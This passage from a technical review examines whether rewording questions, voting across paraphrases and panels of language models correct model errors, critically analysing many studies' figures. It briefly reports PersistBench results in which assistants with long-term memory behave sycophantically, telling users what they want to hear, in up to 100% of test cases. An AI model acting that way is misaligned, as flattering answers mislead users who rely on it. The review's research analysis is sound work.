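The opposite test keeps the misconception and changes the phrasing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded samples of questions from TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. They tested 13 models at temperature zero, so that any change in the answers would come from the wording rather than random sampling. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The table shows the results for the questions that GPT-4.1, the study's strongest general model on factual questions,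 didn't answer correctly in their original wording.

| Question set | Missed in original wording | Of these, right in at least one rewording | Of these, "correct" the most common result across rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 61.7% | 20.4% | 7.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 44.8% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 6.0% | 48.3% | 22.4% |

For SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, the missed questions include those the model declined to answer. A little over half of the TruthfulQA misses persisted in every rewording, so many of them did not depend on one particular phrase. But GPT-4.1 got the other 45% right at least once, so many errors depend on the wording even in a set of questions about misconceptions.

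The last column agrees with the medians from the smaller models. On all three sets, for most of the errors that at least one rewording corrected, the most common answer was still wrong. Rewording can thus show that a model can produce the right answer even when a vote would probably not select it.

### How far results from small models carry over

Whether errors become more persistent as models grow seems to depend on the task. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, with reasoning mode off. On GSM8K, the largest model made far fewer errors than the smallest, but a smaller share of them (46% versus 69%) was corrected by at least one rewording. Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they sampled a fixed prompt repeatedly.

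Some of this trend may come from faults in the test. If the answer key is wrong, a capable model will be marked wrong on every wording, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors when there are fewer real ones. The rewordings were also imperfect, and human reviewers disagreed with the automatic checks on about 8% of the GSM8K pairs. Flawed rewordings might explain why nearly every model's average accuracy on the set fell by 3 to 6 percentage points after rewording.

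The trend was the opposite on SimpleQA, where at least one rewording corrected 0.3% of the misses for the smallest Qwen3 model, 5% for the largest and 20% for GPT-4.1. A small model has never learned most of these obscure facts, so no wording can help it recall them. A larger model may have learned more of them but recall them only when the question is worded in certain ways. Errors on TruthfulQA showed no steady trend with model size. Turning on the reasoning mode made them more persistent in four of the six sizes and less persistent in the other two.

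Even for a single model, the share of correctable errors can vary greatly between studies. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the two models for which Kim and colleagues found that at least one variation corrected 62% of the errors. Faghih and colleagues found that a rewording corrected only 1.7% of its misses on SimpleQA, but in their study the model had declined to answer 96% of the questions in their original wording. Kim and colleagues used instructions that demanded an answer, included easier questions from TriviaQA and tried more variations.

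A stronger model can also get a question wrong after rewording that it had answered correctly before. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but other models get them wrong. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. GPT-5, the most accurate model in the study, got 4% to 10% of these questions wrong after one rewording, depending on the question set and the version of the rewriting model. It got 12% to 26% wrong in at least one of five rewordings. For Qwen2.5-3B, whose mistakes had guided the rewriting model's training, the corresponding ranges were 30% to 48% and 71% to 87%.

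GPT-5's new errors were concentrated on certain questions. In the set with the most failures, a single rewording caused an error 9.9% of the time. If each of five rewordings had failed independently at that rate, 41% of the questions would have had at least one error, but only 26% did. Some questions were evidently much more vulnerable than others, as expected when p(x) varies. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the rewriting model was looking for wordings that cause failures. A user who rewords questions without that aim would probably see fewer errors.

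### Values, political leanings and sycophancy

Questions about values usually have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't estimate p(x) for them. They can still measure whether a model's answers favor the same side in every wording. If so, a user who rewords the question to average out a bias will keep getting the biased answer.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that models including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 gave relatively consistent answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. They used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to test critics' claim that language models are too inconsistent to have stable leanings. They note that their results differ from earlier findings.

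The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. This difference appeared in models that had received further training after learning to predict text. Base models, which hadn't received it, were more consistent overall and about equally consistent across topics. A single answer about euthanasia is therefore weaker evidence of a model's general leaning than a single answer about Thanksgiving.

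Voting can turn a weak leaning into a strong one. If a model favours one side of a dispute in 70% of wordings, a majority of eleven randomly chosen wordings will favour that side 92% of the time. Reporting only the majority answer would make the model look much more decided than it is, while reporting how the answers divide would show that nearly a third of the wordings led to the other side.

*PersistBench* (2026) provides some evidence that bad behaviour in newer models also persists after rewording. It tests assistants that store long-term memories about their users. It looks for "cross-domain leakage", where a memory about one subject affects an answer about an unrelated one, and for sycophancy, where the assistant tells users what they want to hear. The researchers reworded 50 of the test cases to check whether the failures depended on particular phrases. Leakage changed from 36% to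 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 was sycophantic in 52% of cases both before and after rewording.

Stable rates like these don't prove that the same cases failed each time. GPT-5.2's 52% amounts to 26 failures out of 50 in each version, and the two groups could have shared as few as two cases. Gemini 3 Pro's leakage rates were 68% and 76%, which add up to 144%, so at least 44% of the cases must have failed in both wordings. Its sycophancy rate was 100% in both versions, so every case failed twice and voting over the two wordings could not have removed any failures.

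## Experiments that vote across rewordings

A fair test of voting across rewordings compares it with voting across the same number of answers to one wording. Voting across repeated answers already removes errors that vary at random, so a comparison with a single answer would attribute that gain to the rewording as well.

### Combining wordings of factual questions

Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Rephrasing to Remember*, had a model write up to two rewordings of a factual question and then answer all the versions together. For each version, the model computes the probability of every possible next token. The method averages these probabilities across the versions, adds the token with the highest average to the answer under every version, and repeats. This works like a vote in which each wording's vote can be split among several tokens.

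The experiments tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 200 questions from each of two sets. MyriadLAMA tests the recall of single facts, and HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts. With five example questions in the prompt, the largest model's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.5% on HotpotQA and from 36.5% to 46.0% on MyriadLAMA. Without examples, it rose from 10.5% to 24.5% on HotpotQA and from 23.5% to 28.0% on MyriadLAMA. Part of the gain without examples may come from better-formatted answers, because the scoring accepted only answers that matched the reference text, and the model had no examples showing what form to use.

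Individually, the rewordings usually did slightly worse than the original question, so the gain came from combining them. The smallest model's accuracy on MyriadLAMA fell from 27.0% to 12.5% with examples in the prompt. The small models often wrote meaningless text or copied the examples instead of rewording the question.

The baseline in this experiment was a single answer to the original question. Because the models always picked the most likely token, asking the original question three times would have given the same answer each time, so the improvement must have come from the new wordings. But the experiment doesn't show whether rewording works better than asking the original question three times with random sampling.

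### Forty samples of one wording or of eight

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a fair comparison on mathematics problems in *Paraphrase and Solve*. They took 40 samples per problem in every condition and used the same model to reword and solve the problems. The table shows how often the most common answer was correct.

| Model | Problem set | 40 samples of the original | 40 samples of one rewording | 5 samples of each of 8 rewordings |
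|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | AQuA | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | MATH | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU (mathematics) | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 58.7% | 51.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | AQuA | 40.5% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | MATH | 10.5% | 24.6% | 28.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | MMLU (mathematics) | 32.8% | 27.2% | 35.6% |

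Replacing the original question with one rewording lowered accuracy in seven of the eight rows, but spreading the samples over eight rewordings gave higher accuracy than the original in every row. The gains were between 0.5 and 3 percentage points, except for Llama on MATH, where a single rewording already more than doubled the score. Each set has at most 300 problems, so these gains amount to nine problems or fewer, and their consistent direction is better evidence than any one row.

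Voting across eight mediocre rewordings can be more accurate than voting on one. Suppose the model always answers correctly on 70% of the possible rewordings of a question and always gives the same wrong answer on the rest. If a user picks one rewording at random and samples it 40 times, the vote is wrong 30% of the time. If the user instead takes five samples from each of eight random rewordings, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

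On GSM8K, 11.7% of rewordings raised GPT-3.5's share of right answers by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. Zhou and colleagues think voting across rewordings still improves accuracy because a helpful rewording concentrates the samples on the right answer, while a harmful one mostly scatters them over many wrong answers, none of which gets enough votes to win.

Rewording improved accuracy on a problem about Jenna, who has four roommates and splits a $100 monthly electricity bill equally with them. The question is how much each roommate pays in a year. With the original wording, 80% of GPT-3.5's samples answered $300, the result of dividing the bill among four people instead of five, and 15% gave the right answer, $240. When a rewording described Jenna as sharing an apartment with four other people, 95% of the samples were right.

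Zhou and colleagues report the largest gains on "hard" problems, those on which at most half of the original samples were right. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the vote's accuracy on these problems rose from 24.5% to 39.4% with eight rewordings. Some of that rise is probably chance, because a model tends to do better on a second attempt at problems chosen for its poor first results. The original vote was right on every problem outside the hard group, but the overall figures imply that the vote across rewordings got about 2.5% of those wrong.

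Sampling the original wording at higher temperatures did not produce similar gains. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on a quarter of MMLU and a quarter of AQuA, accuracy on the hard problems rose by about 3 points on MMLU and not at all on AQuA. On the full sets, eight rewordings had raised it by 8 points on MMLU and 11 on AQuA.

Zhou and colleagues also tried showing the model examples of rewordings that had helped on other problems. This usually worked better than a plain request to reword, but finding such examples requires problems with known answers. In tests on 100 problems per set, GPT-4 gained 0 to 4 points from this version.

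The benefit appears to be small for newer models as well. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested Claude 4.5 Haiku on 400 questions from each of six sets. Voting across rewordings raised average accuracy by 1.8 points over a single answer, and voting over repeated samples raised it by 0.9. They describe this as a comparison at a matched number of queries, but the main results use whichever number of queries (two, four or six) did best for each method on separate questions. On MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice set where rewording led by 1.5 points, rewording used six queries and repeated sampling used two. On a set of mathematics problems, repeated sampling nearly caught up with rewording when both used ten queries.

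Larger models in the same family gained less. On MMMLU, voting across rewordings beat a single answer by 2.75 percentage points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 0.25 (one question in 400) for Opus, the largest.

### A robot policy trained on one wording per task

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Its main example, OpenVLA, had been fine-tuned for LIBERO, a simulated test. Each version of the model was trained on only ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task, and the standard test uses the same sentences.

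A movement is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the arm in each direction. Li and colleagues split the movement that the model proposes for wording *k* into three parts:

$$A^{(k)} = a^{*} + b_k + \varepsilon_k .$$

Here *a*\* is a correct movement, *b*ₖ is a bias that recurs whenever the model reads that wording, and *ε*ₖ is random noise that averages out to zero. If the noise is independent between queries, the average of *K* proposals has the expected squared error

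$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{A} - a^{*} \rVert^{2} \;=\; \Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} b_k \Bigr\rVert^{2} \;+\; \frac{1}{K^{2}}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert^{2} .$$

Taking more samples of one wording shrinks the noise term but not the bias term, because every *b*ₖ is the same. With different wordings, the biases can cancel. Suppose the arm should move 10 centimetres. Without noise, three wordings with biases of +3, −1 and −2 centimetres give an average of 10 centimetres, while biases of +3, +2 and +4 give an average of 13.

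Proposed movements rarely match exactly, so Li and colleagues couldn't count votes. Instead, at each step the robot carried out the proposed movement with the smallest total distance to the others. The table shows how often OpenVLA completed its task in 250 trials on LIBERO-Spatial, where the hardest part is finding the right bowl from a description of its position.

| Instruction given to the model | Success | Change from training instruction |
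|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% | |
| One rewording | 47.6% | −38.0 points |
| Vote over three rewordings | 53.2% | −32.4 points |
| Vote over four samples of one rewording | 58.0% | −27.6 points |
| Vote over the training instruction and three rewordings | 68.8% | −16.8 points |
| Vote over four samples of the training instruction | 86.4% | +0.8 points |

Voting across three rewordings did 5.6 points better than using one, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting across four samples from one rewording did 10.4 points better than using its most likely movements, which suggests that random noise caused some of the failures. The two votes can't be compared fairly because the first used three queries per step and the second used four, and the difference between them could also be due to chance. Both still did far worse than the training instruction, so most of the loss came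 from biases that voting didn't remove.

The robot performed worse when rewordings were added to the training instruction than when it used that instruction alone. The vote chose the training instruction's proposal at only 28% of steps, hardly more than the 25% expected from a random choice among four. The model's confidence was little help in finding a good wording. When the robot followed whichever of the three rewordings the model was most confident about, it succeeded 57.6% of the time.

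A newer version of the model, OpenVLA-OFT, lost only 1 to 3 points from a rewording on three of the four LIBERO task sets and 10.4 points on the fourth. To find out why, Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task. On one of the three sets with small losses, it still completed the original task 96% of the time, apparently because it could infer the task from the scene. On the fourth set, where the scene doesn't indicate the task, it never completed the original one. A model can therefore be insensitive to rewording because it hardly uses the instruction.

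Training on rewordings worked much better than voting across them. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on its original demonstrations, replacing the ten instructions with 210 rewordings. It then succeeded 83.6% of the time with reworded instructions, 2 points more than with the original wording. After the same amount of extra training on the original instructions, rewording still lowered the success rate by 32 points. The improvement extended to rewordings not used in training, and the model still failed almost always when given the wrong instruction, so it hadn't learned to ignore the words. After training on rewordings, voting across wordings no longer did harm, but it brought no measurable gain.

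### Whether the rewordings kept their meaning

If a rewording changes the task, a different response isn't an error. Li and colleagues had one language model write the reworded instructions and another check them. The checker rejected between 2% and 9% of each type of rewording, including one that told the robot to drop an object instead of placing it. One author then judged 240 of the accepted rewordings without knowing their type or task set, and decided that 78 of them, almost a third, changed the task.

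The main result changed little when Li and colleagues counted only the trials whose rewording the author had accepted as equivalent. The loss from one rewording was 35.7 points instead of 38.0, and the other recalculated losses also stayed within their original margins of error. The votes were harder to check because they could follow a different wording at every step. On the two tasks where the author had accepted all three rewordings, the vote that included the training instruction still lost 28 points. One person who knew the study's hypotheses made these judgments, but changes in meaning don't seem to explain the failure.

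Mathematics problems can also lose a detail in rewording. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Howie buys one vanilla and one chocolate cupcake for each of 27 people, or 54 in total. The reworded problem mentions both flavours but no longer makes clear that everyone gets one of each. GPT-3.5's share of right answers fell from 80% to 25%, and its most common answer became 27, which fits a reasonable reading of the new text.

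A rewording can also help by making the question clearer. The new version of Jenna's problem makes it easier to see that five people share the bill. The added clarity is useful to someone who wants the right answer, but it makes the experiment a less strict test of whether the model responds differently to equivalent questions. Li and colleagues told their rewording model to leave any ambiguity in place.

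### Different strategies for the same problem

Another way to vary the prompt is to keep the question and change the instructions for solving it. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition, which has 50 very hard problems with numerical answers, hoping that different strategies would lead to different errors and so raise the effective number of votes. The model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each problem. In the baseline, all eight used the same prompt, and the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

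The alternative prompts told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique. One mixture used the original prompt for five of the eight attempts, and another used it for three. Each solved 40 problems, while an equal mixture of all four prompts solved 38. These scores are all within the normal variation between runs, so they don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity makes performance worse, but they do show that the mixtures brought no large gain.

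One likely reason is that the alternative strategies were no better than the original. Each used alone for all eight attempts, they solved 37, 39 and 36 problems, so a mixture probably replaces some attempts with less accurate ones. Nitarach also argues that sampling at a temperature of 1 already makes the attempts different enough. If so, mixing strategies should help more at a lower temperature, but at 0.5 the equal mixture solved 36 problems and the original prompt alone solved 38.

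Nitarach's other argument, that the attempts' errors were already negatively correlated, rests on a faulty calculation. For a problem with *v* right answers in *N* attempts, the paper estimates the correlation as

$$\hat\rho \;=\; \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \left(\dfrac{v}{N}\right)^{2}}{\dfrac{v}{N}\left(1-\dfrac{v}{N}\right)} \;=\; -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

The number of right answers cancels out of the estimate, so eight attempts give −1/7 for every problem with at least one right and one wrong answer. The estimates therefore contain no information about how the model's errors are related.

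The strategies also left the text of each problem unchanged, including any misleading phrase, so Nitarach's result is weak evidence about rewording the problems themselves.

Different instructions can help when each directs the model to something the others may not cover. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a vote among twelve prompts that check different aspects of a proof. With gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model, this vote was more accurate than repeating the best single prompt twelve times. The repeated prompt did worse even though the researchers chose its voting threshold after seeing which worked best.

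### When rewording helps

Rewording can correct an error only if some wordings lead to the right answer and the others don't all lead to the same wrong one. Guo and colleagues tested this with sets of five rewordings of MyriadLAMA questions. They recorded how many of the five gave the right answer alone, then combined them. When none did, the combined answer was right only 4% to 5% of the time, depending on the model. With one it was right 21% to 36% of the time, with two 54% to 67%, and with three 80% to 95%. A strict majority vote would always fail with two right answers out of five, so the wrong wordings must often have led to different answers or given them less support. About a third of the errors in Kim and colleagues' study were not corrected by any rewording, so voting could not fix them either.

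The rewordings also need to work nearly as well as the original. In most of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, switching to a single rewording lowered the score by 2 to 8 points, and combining eight more than made up for the loss. OpenVLA lost 38 points from a single rewording, too much for a vote to recover. Anyone who has questions with known answers can measure this loss before relying on the method.

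Changes that damage a question can make answers disagree often without improving accuracy much. Kozodoi and colleagues also added random typing errors to their questions. The answers disagreed on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for rewordings and 22.8% for repeated samples. Accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, less than with rewordings.

Even when the vote doesn't change the answer, a user can judge how far to trust it from how the votes split. According to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), sampling across rewordings made estimates of a model's uncertainty match its actual reliability more closely, without lowering its accuracy.

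## Whether votes from different models are independent

If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, a user can ask other models, which may not share the error. Whether a vote among them helps depends partly on what it is compared with. The same vote can be more accurate than the average model on the panel, less accurate than the best one, and far less accurate than a vote among independent models would be.

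### Panels compared with their best member

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two sets of 1,000 questions, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third set, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The answer key for all three sets was the most common answer among 100 people. On RewardBench, the models picked the better of two chatbot responses.

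| Question set | Effective number of votes | Best single model | Vote of nine | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each model keeps its own pattern of errors but errs independently of the others. On the first three sets, the real panel scored 8 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. It also did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible 0.2-point gain on MNLI.

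Voting did beat the average model. The nine models were right on 67.5% of the MNLI questions on average, so a user who didn't know which model was best would have gained 4.5 points by voting. Finding the best model requires questions with known answers.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 questions where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. But it was wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous questions, while independent voters would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of them.

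The simulation already allows for some questions being harder than others, and the paper concludes that shared difficulty explains only 7% of the gap on MNLI. That estimate is probably too low, because the paper measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and different questions may be hard for language models. When Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, almost all of the correlation between non-communicating copies of a model disappeared. Whatever the cause of the correlation, a majority vote fails on any question that most of the models get wrong.

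Some of the shared errors may occur because the models apply the label "contradiction" more broadly than people do. It was the right answer to 16.5% of the MNLI questions, but wrongly choosing it accounted for half of the confusions on questions that all nine models missed. Ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, though, since the nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

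The paper also estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours people because the answer key is their own most common answer, so they can never be wrong as a group.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. It averaged 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same family. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy to 69.2%.

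Giving more accurate models more weight raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points, even though the weights came from questions with known answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports better results for rules that use information beyond the vote counts, so the benefit of such rules may depend on which models vote.

A newer set of models shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and almost 10 points above their average of 74.6%, though the researchers conclude that voting does not help.

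Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is less extreme than it looks if it means the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, because two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed doctrine.

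At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% therefore doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote fails, and it is no evidence that a better voting rule could recover that answer.

Weaker members can make a panel's vote less accurate, but leaving them out doesn't guarantee an improvement. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from its five best small judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, even with the advantage of being picked after the results were known.

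A panel can also require more than a simple majority, which makes sense if accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to show that correlation can change how many votes such a panel should require. Designers can account for the correlation when they choose the threshold, but this can't remove the errors that remain in even a very large panel.

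### Five voting rules and no consistent gain

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether any voting rule makes answers more truthful when nobody can check them. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models, with 4 to 235 billion weights, and also pooled the samples into a panel of 125 votes. The questions, which all had two possible answers, came from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and a new set about events after the models' training.

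The researchers tried five rules for choosing an answer. Four were taking a majority vote, taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by how popular the model expected its answer to be. The fifth, called "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

That rule can find the right answer when most voters are wrong. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know it isn't, but they also know the mistake is common and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 92% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%), but only 80% say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and it wins. The rule works only when a minority knows the right answer and also knows that the majority gets it wrong.

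None of the five rules consistently improved on a single sample, but the study was too small to rule out moderate gains. On 100 BoolQ questions, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but the margin of error was about 8 points in each direction. On questions about future events, single samples were right about half the time, so there was little knowledge for any vote to combine.

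The Com2Sense results are only weak evidence that voting did harm. Voting appeared to lower the accuracy of three models by 23 to 24 points each. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20B fell from 62.5% to 38.9%, which is possible only if, on the questions where the vote was wrong, an average of at least 38% of the samples were right. Votes that close should often change when repeated, but the winner on Com2Sense changed between two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The accuracy figures with and without voting may therefore describe different sets of answers.

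Across all four sets, the most frequent answer changed in 2.9% of cases between temperatures of 0.7 and 1, so more randomness rarely changed the result of a vote. The individual samples may still have varied, since an answer that appears in 80% of samples will win nearly every vote of 25.

On the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, single samples were right 10% to 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models failed, which helps explain these low scores. Reversing the "surprisingly popular" rule scored 80% on these questions, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the rule's signal tended to favor wrong answers. But reversing a plain majority vote would also have scored 71% to 91%, depending on the model. In an appendix, they report large gains from the normal rule on this set, which contradicts the main text and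 the paper's own figures of 8% to 29% for single models.

### Agreement about random strings

Models might agree because they learned the same facts and misconceptions. To look for other causes, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Although no choice was right, several pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation as high as 0.35.

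The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for how often each model chooses each letter, so two models that both tend to choose C, whatever the string, would score 0. The models must have been responding to the strings in similar ways. For example, they might have tended to choose a letter from A to D that appeared in the string.

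The experiment shows that a lack of shared knowledge doesn't make models independent, but it can't measure how much such habits contribute to errors on real questions, where a model has better reasons to prefer one answer.

### Why voting works in mathematics

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in mathematics because a verifier, such as a proof checker, can filter out the wrong ones. This doesn't explain why self-consistency works on Wang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, since that method counts answers without checking them. Nitarach calls majority voting the standard approach in competition mathematics. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites typical gains of 5% to 20% on sets that include StrategyQA and ARC, which are not mathematics tests.

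The researchers' own measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the right answer is often the most common one. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model, so on the rest a vote found the right answer without a verifier. On the harder AIME problems, the range was 4% to 76%. A verifier is useful when the right answer appears among the samples but isn't the most common.

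Two-option questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for voting, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer, whereas in mathematics they often scatter across several. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, however, describe two-option questions as the most favourable setting.

### Whether stronger models make more similar errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, covers more than 350 models and uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where questions have four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42%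 of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often. Models from the same company matched only 2 points more often. Two HELM models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so they may be the same model, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

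Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that similarity rose with accuracy among 130 models, on both sets of questions they used. They measured similarity as how much more two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared only models from different developers to limit the effect of models being trained on each other's outputs.

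The questions could explain part of this trend. Mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of accurate models' errors, and on those questions good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The questions that accurate models miss may also be harder, though Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased only slightly with difficulty.

Even if the trend is real, panels of stronger models can share fewer errors in total. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same answer on half of those. They share a wrong answer on 15% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on 8% and give the same answer on three quarters of those, they share a wrong answer on only 6%. A larger share of the strong models' errors would remain after a vote, but there would be fewer of them.

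Models can also all be wrong without choosing the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 ten-option questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about what random choice would produce to 100%. At least 36 models chose the same answer on only seven of the questions. A majority vote would have been wrong on all 160, but on many of them the split would have given a user reason to distrust the winning answer.

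### Why one study finds 60% overlap and another 9.6%

Tan and colleagues report a much lower rate of shared errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that same answer on only 9.6%. They conclude that self-consistent errors are mostly specific to one model.

This figure is compatible with the 60% from HELM and the 87% from the Colombian benchmark because the calculations start from different sets of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues started with questions that both models got wrong, and Manrique and colleagues looked only at the models that had failed. Tan and colleagues started with questions that one model got wrong, including those the other model answered correctly.

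Suppose model A always answers 100 questions wrong. Model B is consistently wrong on 16 of them and gives A's answer on 60% of those 16, so it repeats A's error on an average of 9.6 of the 100 questions. The figure for these two models would be 60% in the study that counts only the questions both get consistently wrong, and 9.6% in the study that counts all the questions A gets wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer. On HELM, a pair did so about 60% of the time when both models were wrong, but 24% of the time when at least one was wrong. If two models have equal error rates, these figures imply that when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer about 34% of the time.

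Several differences could explain why 34% is well above 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used questions with open answers, where two models have more ways to be wrong. Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger than Qwen2.5-14B. Their test requires every sample to match, so it leaves out many errors that would still win a majority vote. The 9.6% is therefore a low estimate of how often the second model would make the same mistake, and it comes from a single pair of models.

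### A second model as a checker

A second model can be useful as a checker even when its vote doesn't help the right answer win, because a checker only has to reveal that an answer is doubtful. Suppose two models are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, and their errors overlap as much as the HELM averages imply. Both would be wrong on about 114 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 69 of those.

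If a user treats every disagreement as a warning, the second model flags 131 of the first model's 200 errors. It also raises 86 false alarms, on questions where the first model was right and the second was wrong. The models agree on the remaining 783 questions, where the error rate is 8.8% instead of 20%. A vote between the two models couldn't settle any of the 217 disagreements, so the user still needs a person, a reliable document or some other source of evidence.

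*SAC3* (2023) describes a model that repeatedly said 3691 is not prime, claiming it was divisible by 7 and 13. A second model correctly said that it is prime. The first model's samples all agreed, so comparing them with each other could not expose the error. Comparing them with the second model's answer did, as did rewording the question.

A second model can check the first model's answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had the second model read the answer and measured how improbable each token was under that model. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this signal predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50, respectively.

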